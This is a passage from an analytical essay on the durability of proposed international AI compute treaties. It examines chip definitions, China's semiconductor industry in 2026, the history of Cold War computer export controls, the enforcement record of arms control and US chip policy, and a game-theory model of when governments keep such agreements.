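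Plan A would cap or redesign consumer chips if consumer computing power neared twice its current level, probably in the mid-2030s. But doubling that computing power would only halve the share of devices that a run needs, and better algorithms would halve it in less than eight months at $g = 3$. After nine years at that rate, a model as capable as today's best would need about a 20,000th of the compute, or a few tens of thousands of ordinary devices. If regulators halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the model would still need millions of devices after nine years, which would be much harder to assemble secretly.

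The remedies therefore address the smaller of the two trends. Plan A's limits on research do more than its limits on laptops to keep ordinary computers safe to leave alone. The estimate is also for today's frontier models, and a dangerous model might need far more compute than they did. That would delay the danger, but not by much. If the model needed 1,000 times as much compute, better algorithms would make up the difference in just over six years at $g = 3$.

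Gaming cards are a more immediate problem than phones. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end card released in 2022, has about a third of an H100's processing performance by the measure in American export rules. It has less than a third of the memory and much slower links to other chips, so a rack of them makes a poor training cluster. But anyone can buy one in a shop, and a legal definition of an AI chip has to either include or exclude it.

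### Can the law define an AI chip?

American export rules define AI chips mainly by total processing performance. This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits lets officials compare the H100 with a chip that does more operations on shorter, less precise numbers.

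Nvidia has repeatedly designed products to stay within these rules. The first version of the rules, in October 2022, covered only powerful chips that also had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its best products and kept selling them to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and set the main threshold at a performance score of 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

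Newer designs make any single measure less reliable. Since January 2026 the department has been willing to consider sales to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its external memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Groq's chips keep their working memory on the processor, so they would score zero on the memory test even though the latest design can move about 150,000 gigabytes a second internally. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which makes per-chip limits hard to compare. FuriosaAI builds its processors around a more complex basic operation, so one of its operations may do more work than one of Nvidia's. Taalas builds a particular model into the silicon, so its chip can run that model but cannot train another.

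Peak speed is also a poor guide to what a chip achieves in practice. Well-tuned training runs use about 35 to 50 per cent of it, and poorly tuned ones may use 10 to 20 per cent. Better software can therefore double or triple a cluster's useful output without changing how the law rates it.

A definition is still possible. Most of the unusual designs are for running models, and memory on the processor holds so little data that a large model has to be spread across many chips. The law can also define a controlled object by its total capacity, as the MIRI draft does when it counts a cluster in H100-equivalents, though officials would still need a conversion rate for every design. Delay is the greater difficulty. The Commerce Department took a year to respond to the A800, which Nvidia sold lawfully in the meantime. A regime with auditors in the chip factories could examine each new design before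 mass production instead of relying on a formula written for the previous generation.

### China's chip industry in late 2026

New designs can be audited only in countries that let auditors in. If China stays outside the controls, its own factories are the most important source of uncontrolled chips.

Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the market. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave these figures to a congressional committee in April. He expected Huawei to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and reported that Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators.

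Huawei rates the 950PR at about half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so 750,000 of them would equal roughly 375,000 H100s. That is less than 2 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and little more than half of what smugglers had brought into China by then. Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by connecting hundreds or thousands of them into one system, but this uses more electricity.

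In September, Huawei said its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with a new generation every year until 2029 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, in the state-run *Global Times*). But the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Designing chips faster adds little compute if factories cannot make enough of them.

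Chan regards factory capacity as the main bottleneck. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to expose the same layer of a chip several times with older equipment. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so fewer of the finished chips work. SMIC (China's largest contract chipmaker), its rival Hua Hong and a network of factories linked to Huawei hope to raise output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

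SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, presents this as evidence that Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones. But the AI-related products that beat SMIC's expectations included controllers, specialty memory and a type of chip often used to manage power, which go into AI equipment but are not the processors that train models. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, and thinks computing chips may stay scarce after that.

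Huawei's phones show that Chinese factories can produce chips in volume. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. But phone chips also need advanced production lines, so a shortage of capacity forces Huawei to choose between phones and AI chips.

Memory is another constraint. In late October, CXMT, China's leading memory maker, planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix (Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters). At those yields, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. A month later, no Chinese company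 was making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping its own version without naming the supplier, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

CXMT's third-quarter revenue was $17.8 billion, seven times what it was a year earlier. Its chief executive credited new capacity and higher prices during a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). This revenue pays for further investment, but it is little evidence of whether CXMT can make the kind of memory that AI chips need.

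China is making uneven progress in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says that its "dry" machines, a generation older than the immersion type, have processed more than 10 million wafers on commercial production lines. By April SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine, and production of such machines has since begun. Chan also cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though he thinks commercial use is probably years away. The evidence suggests that the second supply chain works but is small and wasteful, and that it is about to grow quickly.

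### Did export controls slow China or spur it?

The case that controls slowed China starts with its poor chipmaking equipment. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concludes that this equipment leaves China with weaker chips, lagging models and a dependence on foreign cloud computing. It attributes much of China's progress to gaps in the rules. China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, and its factories can keep restricted machines running because the controls on servicing are incomplete.

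Chan agrees that controls have made large-scale compute harder for Chinese developers to obtain, but adds that money is also scarce. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Some of the gap in compute would therefore exist even without controls.

American export controls may have spurred China's chip industry. China set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030, but Chan argues that American restrictions made this an urgent national programme. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China, and the Biden administration restricted AI chips and more chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to work with Huawei and Cambricon instead, which gave the two suppliers customers, revenue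 and help improving their software.

Market share is weak evidence for this second account. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts, but domestic firms can win 90 per cent of a market simply because their foreign rivals have left. AI depends on the total compute available, which could be lower than if Nvidia were still selling freely.

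Chinese state media make two claims that are hard to reconcile. Zhang's article says tighter controls are accelerating self-sufficiency. An analyst in Ma's article on SMIC says the trend is unstoppable whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls. If the analyst is right, the controls cannot have done much to cause the trend, and lifting them would not reverse it.

Chan thinks the controls slow China's AI in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the medium and long term, which seems the most plausible reading. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while a ban on selling them chipmaking machines limits what they can make for that market. Together, the two bans delay a rival most when the ban on machines is strict, and the committee's findings suggest that it hasn't been.

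Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. If they arrive before about 2030, several years of chip scarcity in China may matter much more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2038. If they arrive later, the United States may have used up its advantage too soon.

### What changes if China joins

A second supply chain undermines a control that only the United States and its allies enforce. Once Huawei can make enough good chips, refusing to sell Nvidia's no longer keeps compute from China, however strictly the United States polices its ports. Huawei could also supply any other country that Washington wants to exclude.

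A treaty that included China would put the same factories under inspection. Alexander's account of Plan A on Astral Codex Ten lists SMIC and Huawei beside TSMC, Intel and Nvidia among the companies whose sales both governments would audit. Each additional chipmaker means more sites to inspect, but advanced factories are few, huge and conspicuous. Chips that Huawei made under inspection would go to monitored data centres and add nothing to $h$.

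A Chinese supply chain would still weaken the treaty in some ways. China would lose less by leaving, since it could keep making AI chips without foreign suppliers. It might also ask for better terms before joining. A domestic equipment industry would make a secret factory easier to build, because nobody abroad would notice the machine purchases.

Low yields could also help a cheating factory hide chips. Suppose 28 per cent of a factory's chips work but its managers report 25 per cent. They could divert more than a tenth of the good chips and record them as scrap. Under-reporting by the same three points at a factory with a true yield of 70 per cent would hide only about 4 per cent of the good chips. Auditors would therefore have to count and test the rejects, especially in the years before Chinese yields improve.

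Ansari warns that a few companies' dominance of chipmaking is ending, while the most useful on-chip controls are still years away. That could be fatal to a unilateral regime, because controls that Nvidia builds into its chips have no effect on Huawei's. A joint regime could require both companies to install the controls, so its success depends more on whether China has signed than on how many firms can make the chips.

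### How computer export controls kept retreating

During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers, which a rival could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. From 1991 American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. The United States and Japan, the main manufacturers, agreed that a machine rated at 195 Mtops was a supercomputer and needed strict safeguards.

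Over the next eleven years the threshold rose almost a thousandfold. The main levels are below, by date of announcement. From 1995 they apply to "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Level | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 Mtops | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | Definition of a supercomputer |
| October 1995 | 2,000 Mtops (military buyers); 7,000 (civilian) | Licences for tier 3 |
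| July 1999 | 6,500 (military); 12,300 (civilian) | Licences for tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 (military); 20,000 (civilian) | Licences for tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (all buyers) | Licences for tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 (all buyers) | Licences for tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 (all buyers) | Licences for tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A new metric replaced Mtops |

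The 1995 changes drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the government by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart of Stanford University. The study proposed a test for any such threshold. Its lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computers that governments cannot control. Its upper bound is the performance of the least powerful computers still worth denying because an important military task needs them. A threshold is workable only while the upper bound exceeds the lower one.

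The researchers considered a computer hard to control if it was small and cheap, dealers sold it in large numbers, and the buyer could run and upgrade it without the manufacturer's help. They estimated that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already beyond control in 1995 and that those of about 7,000 would be by 1997. The Clinton administration set its civilian limit at the higher level. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that the study offered little evidence of how widely such machines were available and that nobody had properly assessed what the countries concerned could do with them.

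The threshold then stayed the same for political reasons while computers improved. In 1996 and 1997 Silicon Graphics and IBM supplied computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without the necessary licences, causing a scandal when this was discovered. Congress responded in 1997 with a law that made exporters give ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country. The law also required officials to visit the machines after delivery, and it made the president wait 180 days after telling Congress of any plan to raise the notice level. By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded 2,000 Mtops, and Apple advertised it as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon.

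The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 Mtops for more than three years, then rose about 27-fold over the next two and a half. The increases grew larger partly because officials had fallen so far behind improvements in computers.

The metric's deeper flaw was that it rated machines one at a time. In 1994 NASA researchers linked 16 ordinary PC processors with standard network cables to work on a single problem, and others soon built much bigger clusters. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office called the control system ineffective because a country could buy uncontrolled computers and connect them into a system more powerful than the rules allowed it to import.

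The 2006 metric counted a machine's calculations on 64-bit numbers, the precise kind that scientific simulations need, and gave extra weight to the type of processor used in traditional supercomputers. It would be a poor guide to AI performance today, because training now uses much less precise numbers. Nvidia's B300, one of its fastest AI chips, performs about 1.3 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, while the older H100 performs about 34 trillion. The 2006 formula would therefore rank the B300 far below the H100, even though the B300 is much faster at AI work.

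### The same test for AI chips

By the Stanford researchers' criteria, a single AI chip is nearly uncontrollable because it is small, resellers trade it, and it works without the manufacturer's help. The extent of smuggling is therefore unsurprising. A cluster of 100,000 chips is easier to control because it needs a large building and more than 100 megawatts of power. A threshold for AI should thus apply to clusters, which would also avoid the main mistake of the 1990s.

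For a treaty, the lower bound would be the largest cluster a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper bound would be the smallest cluster that could train a dangerous model in the time available. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower is $R$ in the catch-up formula, which then gives the time until the test fails. For illustration, if a dangerous run needed 10 million H100-equivalents, $R$ would be 100. The threshold would then be workable for about 4.2 years at $g = 3$ if no new chips escaped, and for 3.2 years if hidden clusters also grew at $h = 1.43$.

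The present export controls do worse. China already has nearly two million H100-equivalents from legal purchases, smuggling and its own factories, and the United States cannot take them back. Chinese companies use this compute to train models that are months behind the American frontier. The controls therefore fail the test if they are meant to deny China today's best capabilities. They can pass only if they are meant to preserve a lead, because the amount of compute worth denying then grows as the frontier advances. Even then, passing depends on whether American developers keep adding compute faster than Huawei and smugglers can supply it to China.

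The recent relaxation doesn't follow the logic of the test, although it looks like the retreat of the 1990s. The main threshold of October 2023 was a score of 4,800, and the ceiling for possible sales to China is now 21,000, more than four times as high. Officials in the 1990s could at least argue that buyers would find comparable machines elsewhere. In January 2026 no Chinese factory could supply chips near the new ceiling in large numbers, so the United States gave up control over hardware it could still have withheld in bulk.

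AI chips are in one way easier to regulate than the computers of the 1990s. Those computers used processors made by the million for offices and homes, whereas large AI clusters still depend on a few suppliers of advanced processors, memory and packaging. If inspectors controlled that supply, the lower bound would rise slowly or not at all.

But the upper bound is less stable than it was for nuclear weapons. The United States had designed much of its own arsenal on computers that an ordinary desktop could match by the late 1990s, but the compute needed for the remaining demanding tasks, such as detailed simulations, did not fall by two-thirds every year, as it does for AI training. When common computers improved, officials could raise the threshold and still control the computers needed for the hardest tasks. With AI, regulators have reason to raise the threshold as chips improve, so that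 it spares ordinary users, and to lower it as algorithms improve, so that it still covers dangerous training. Once the two bounds meet, neither raising nor lowering the threshold will make it workable again.

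## Whether governments would keep such an agreement

The fourth premise of the argument against durability is that governments stop enforcing the agreement. This can end a regime in a day, whereas leaks, better algorithms and foreign chips would weaken it over years. A party may cheat in secret or openly withdraw, the agreement may expire, or a new government may lose interest in a rule it inherited. These failures need different remedies, since inspectors can detect secret cheating but cannot stop a party from withdrawing.

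### How arms control agreements have ended

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme until the early 1990s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had inspectors, but only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Both cases involve cheating where nobody was inspecting, but inspectors can also miss things. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from them before 1991, and governments strengthened safeguards in response.

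Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended almost six years before the treaty did. The treaty took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments agreed to the full extension in 2021. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

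For three years, the limits stayed in place with almost none of the treaty's verification. This was tolerable with nuclear weapons because each side could still watch the other's silos, submarines and bombers from space. A compute cap would fare much worse, because satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. Suspension would also get around the MIRI draft's main penalty for withdrawing, which is that a party must surrender its clusters. A party could turn the inspectors away, call this a suspension, and keep its clusters because it had not formally withdrawn.

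The 2015 Iran nuclear deal ended because the United States left it while the inspections were working. Iran had accepted tight limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that it was complying. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, objecting among other things that the main limits would expire. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, although the deal allowed at most 3.67 per cent.

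The Iran deal was not a treaty approved by the Senate, so one president could drop what another had agreed to. But Senate approval is weak protection. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it thirty years earlier. Leaving the Iran deal also did the United States little harm at first, while under the MIRI draft a country that left would lose most of its AI hardware. However, only the threat of force could make the United States or China hand over its chips.

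### The AI Diffusion Rule

American chip policy is a clear example of a new government losing interest. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced AI chips to the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy nothing. Every other country would get a fixed allowance of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, though companies that met strict security rules could exceed it.

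The rule antagonized governments and companies whose cooperation it depended on. It left Poland, the Baltic states, India and Israel out of the top tier. The allowance was also less generous than it looked, because it was set in processing performance and faster chips would use it up sooner. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s would amount to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Oracle, a software company that planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, campaigned against the rule, which would have barred any American cloud company from putting more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in a single middle-tier country.

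Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that it "has never been enforced".

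The smuggling problem behind the rule remained. While repeal was still undecided, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicted that controls on a few suspect countries would push smugglers into others, and that officials tired of chasing them might return to something like the three tiers. The November 2026 rule moves partly back towards that system by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts American companies that report their shipments.

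It also restricts rented computing, which American rules had generally left open to Chinese companies. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying such companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. CSIS cited a projection that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, enough for some 600,000 H100s at about a kilowatt per chip. The new rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, so some of ByteDance's use may continue.

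### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Policy on direct sales to China has changed direction more often.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit earlier American limits | Tighter |
| July 2025 | The administration reverses the halt | Looser |
| Late 2025 | After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump says he will allow sales of the stronger H200 | Looser |
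| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to consider H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| August 2026 | China admits its first H200s, under its own import licences | Looser, on China's side |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s, and Washington restricts rented computing | Tighter |

The H20 reversal took only three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and attached a 25 per cent tariff, which it collects when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve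 sales faster.

Then China held up the chips. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of it had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

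An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so that stockpile would nearly equal everything smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate. The stockpile figure may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them and planned no more shipments, but gave no reason.

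Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns that controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see the same record as a steady expansion of controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". A country deciding whether to rely on an American promise would notice that both descriptions fit. The ban on selling China the most advanced chips has survived four years and a change of president, while the rules for slightly less advanced chips have changed with trade talks and lobbying.

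Officials can also let a rule lapse without repealing it. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Also in November, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new rule on rented computing. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the Treasury and the National Security Council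 had written the rule.

If Trump's account is right, a government put off enforcing its own rule to keep good relations with China. The temptation to do this would be greater under a treaty, because accusing the other side of cheating could end the agreement. Much therefore depends on who can raise a violation. Lawmakers, rival departments and journalists kept pressing the Commerce Department over Megaspeed. In the MIRI draft, several bodies receive the evidence, including each country's intelligence services, so one reluctant ministry could not easily suppress it.

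### Is AI harder to bind than nuclear weapons?

Supporters of a treaty often point to nuclear arms control, and critics answer that AI would be harder to control. One reason is that chips serve the whole economy. A country can have electricity without enriched uranium, but Plan A predicts that almost every business will depend on AI. Shutting down the other side's data centres to punish a violation would therefore do enormous damage and invite the same in return. A government might prefer to overlook a small breach, and its rival would know that.

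On the other hand, both proposals let countries keep the AI they already use. The MIRI draft lets existing models run, and Plan A allows more data centres every year. Countries would give up faster progress, but this is less of a disadvantage if their rivals give it up too. A country that depends on AI would also lose more by openly breaking the agreement, because its own data centres would be the first target.

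Governments are also the only lawful customers for nuclear warheads, whereas companies expect to earn trillions of dollars from AI and lobby accordingly. Oracle campaigned against the Diffusion Rule and Nvidia campaigned over the H200, and each later got the result it wanted, though Oracle had many allies. But one of the industry's main arguments against export controls is that Huawei gains the Chinese market as a result. A treaty that also limited Huawei would weaken that argument, even if chip companies still disliked a cap on their total sales.

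Nuclear deterrence also relies on unmistakable warnings. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can do this. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such clear sign. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, so one side might raise a false alarm or dismiss a real one. This problem is worse for Plan A, whose ceiling depends on what models can do, than for the MIRI draft, whose inspectors mostly count operations.

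Few countries can build the most advanced AI systems, which gives an AI agreement one clear advantage over nuclear arms control. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs about 190 members. American companies and China hold most of the world's AI compute, and the factories that make advanced chips are in a handful of places, so the American and Chinese governments could start a regime alone. This advantage would shrink as better algorithms brought dangerous training within reach of more countries, and the agreement would need other members within a few years.

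### When keeping the agreement pays

Critics also argue that cheating could give a country a decisive advantage. A lead in superintelligence might let it dominate a rival that can retaliate, which a few extra nuclear warheads would not. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows what would have to be true for governments to keep an agreement anyway. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each side chooses whether to keep the agreement or run a covert project. Each cell gives the value to country A, then the value to country B.

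| | B keeps | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without inspection, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had. Now suppose that inspectors catch a covert project in time with probability $p$, and that the agreement then collapses into an open race worth 1 to each side. Let $w$ be the value of winning alone, $k$ the value when both keep the agreement, and $r$ the value of the race. If the other side keeps the agreement, keeping it too is the better choice when

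$$k \ge (1-p)\,w + p\,r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ge \frac{w-k}{w-r}.$$

With the numbers in the table, $p$ must be at least 50 per cent. But a government cannot be certain that the other side is keeping its word. If the other side is cheating, a government that keeps the agreement gets 1 if inspectors catch the cheating and 0 if they don't, for an average of only $p$. The last column shows how confident it would need to be that the other side is keeping its word.

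| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time | Value of cheating on a side that keeps | Better choice if the other side keeps | Confidence needed that the other side is keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | Cheat | None is enough |
| 30% | 3.8 | Cheat | None is enough |
| 50% | 3.0 | Either | 100% |
| 60% | 2.6 | Keep | 50% |
| 80% | 1.8 | Keep | 14% |

Inspection can replace most of the trust that rivals lack, but only once it is fairly good. When it is between 50 and 80 per cent effective, each improvement greatly reduces how much one side has to trust the other. Below 50 per cent, a self-interested government would cheat even if it trusted its partner completely.

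The more a government would gain by winning alone, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating. If winning alone were worth 20 instead of 5, inspectors would need an 89 per cent chance of finding a covert project before it caught up. Deterrence thus also depends on how long catching up takes, which earlier premises affect. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a project each year, and the project starts with a hundredth of the compute it needs. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the project needs 4.2 years to catch up, and inspectors have about a 78 per cent chance of finding it first. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it needs two years and the chance falls to 51 per cent. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes a government more likely to cheat, as well as making its cheating more effective.

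The two sides may also value a race differently. A country that expects to lose might value it at 0.5, and would then keep the agreement if the chance of detection were at least 44 per cent. A leader that valued the race at 2 would require 67 per cent, and one that valued it above 3 would prefer to race. This supports a common reply to critics, that the trailing side gains from an enforced tie. It also implies that the leader is usually harder to keep in the agreement.

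Plan A expects the United States to be well ahead of China in 2029, and China to want a deal for that reason. The critical essay doubts that China will see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China leads in power plants, batteries, industrial robots and many other kinds of production. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, or failed to see how dangerous a gap of a few months could be, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker, but the United States would have more reason to want one. In the model, an agreement is easiest to sustain when neither side is confident of winning. That could describe 2029 if China keeps pace, though Plan A assumes China will fall behind.

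Fear of losing control of AI changes the numbers most. Suppose both governments believe that any uncontrolled push to superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −10 to everyone. Winning alone is then worth 3.5 on average, and an open race is worth slightly less than zero. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe above roughly 13 per cent, neither gains anything by cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement, even without inspectors.

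However, both governments have to share the fear. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of military and economic power would judge its choices by the first set of numbers, and its rival would have to allow for that. Shared fear also doesn't entirely solve the problem of trust. A government convinced that the other side was already cheating would still gain a little by cheating too, since it would face much the same risk of catastrophe either way. Inspection is therefore still necessary to show each side that the other has not started cheating.

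The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, although the chip sales show American departments pursuing different goals. It also assumes that each side chooses once, whereas a real government would choose again every year and after every election. An agreement might therefore suit both countries every year and still end because one leader valued it little. The United States left the Iran deal even though the chance of catching Iran in a large violation was high.

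### Who would decide when the parties disagree

The model also assumes that everyone knows what counts as cheating. In practice, the parties would have to rule on new methods and ambiguous cases. Plan A specifies the monitoring in detail but leaves these decisions to bargaining, as in its example of an AI that learns on the job. More generally, Plan A predicts that a practice will be banned when most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

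According to the critical essay, this omits the main thing that agreements normally supply, a way to settle disputes that doesn't simply favor the more powerful side. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is meant to do this. The essay adds that the omission is probably deliberate, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither country would let others cast the deciding vote.

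The gap could stop governments from signing at all. Each would give its greatest rival the means to cripple its economy in exchange for protection from a danger that is still uncertain. A party might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. According to the essay, China might gain by provoking a mutual shutdown if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's. Chinese leaders might worry about an erratic American president.

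Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to include and might work on it further, but that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the status quo. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A as an alternative to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker answer to the essay's point about adoption, because a government can prefer case-by-case handling to a race and still refuse to expose its economy to disputes handled that way.

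The Iran deal shows that binding procedures are possible in some circumstances. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree on access to a suspected site, an eight-member commission could order it by five votes, with a limit of 24 days for the whole process. Any major party could bring back United Nations sanctions without facing a veto, as Britain, France and Germany did in September 2025. But those rules bound one middle-sized country that faced a coalition. New START, between two equals, had only a joint commission that worked by consensus, and it could not get inspections restarted.

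A deal between the United States and China would resemble New START more closely, so a neutral tiebreaker is unlikely. The parties could still agree in advance on what happens during a deadlock. Plan A could adopt the MIRI draft's default, which keeps a disputed method out of large training runs. Each country could then veto new methods in the other's data centres, and would surely sometimes do so for commercial advantage. But in a dispute like the one in Plan A's example, the method would be suspended from the start, so neither president would have to threaten a shutdown to stop it from spreading.

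## The case for controls that are expected to end

Many advocates of hardware controls accept that leaks, better algorithms, rival factories or a change of government will end them sooner or later. They defend the controls as a way to buy time. Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, argues in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the later superintelligence arrives, the longer people have to get ready for it and to deal with the dangers it brings. The argument has four premises:

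1. The regime delays dangerous AI by some years.
2. People use those years for something that lowers the risk.
3. When the regime ends, the world is no worse off than if it had never existed.
4. There is a planned way out, so that the regime ends when the work is finished and not when it happens to break.

The first premise isn't enough by itself, because a delay that nobody uses only moves the danger to a later date.

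### How many years

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say Plan A aims for roughly a decade of slower development. Governments would choose that schedule, but covert projects limit how long it could safely run. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that, by the team's calculations, a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

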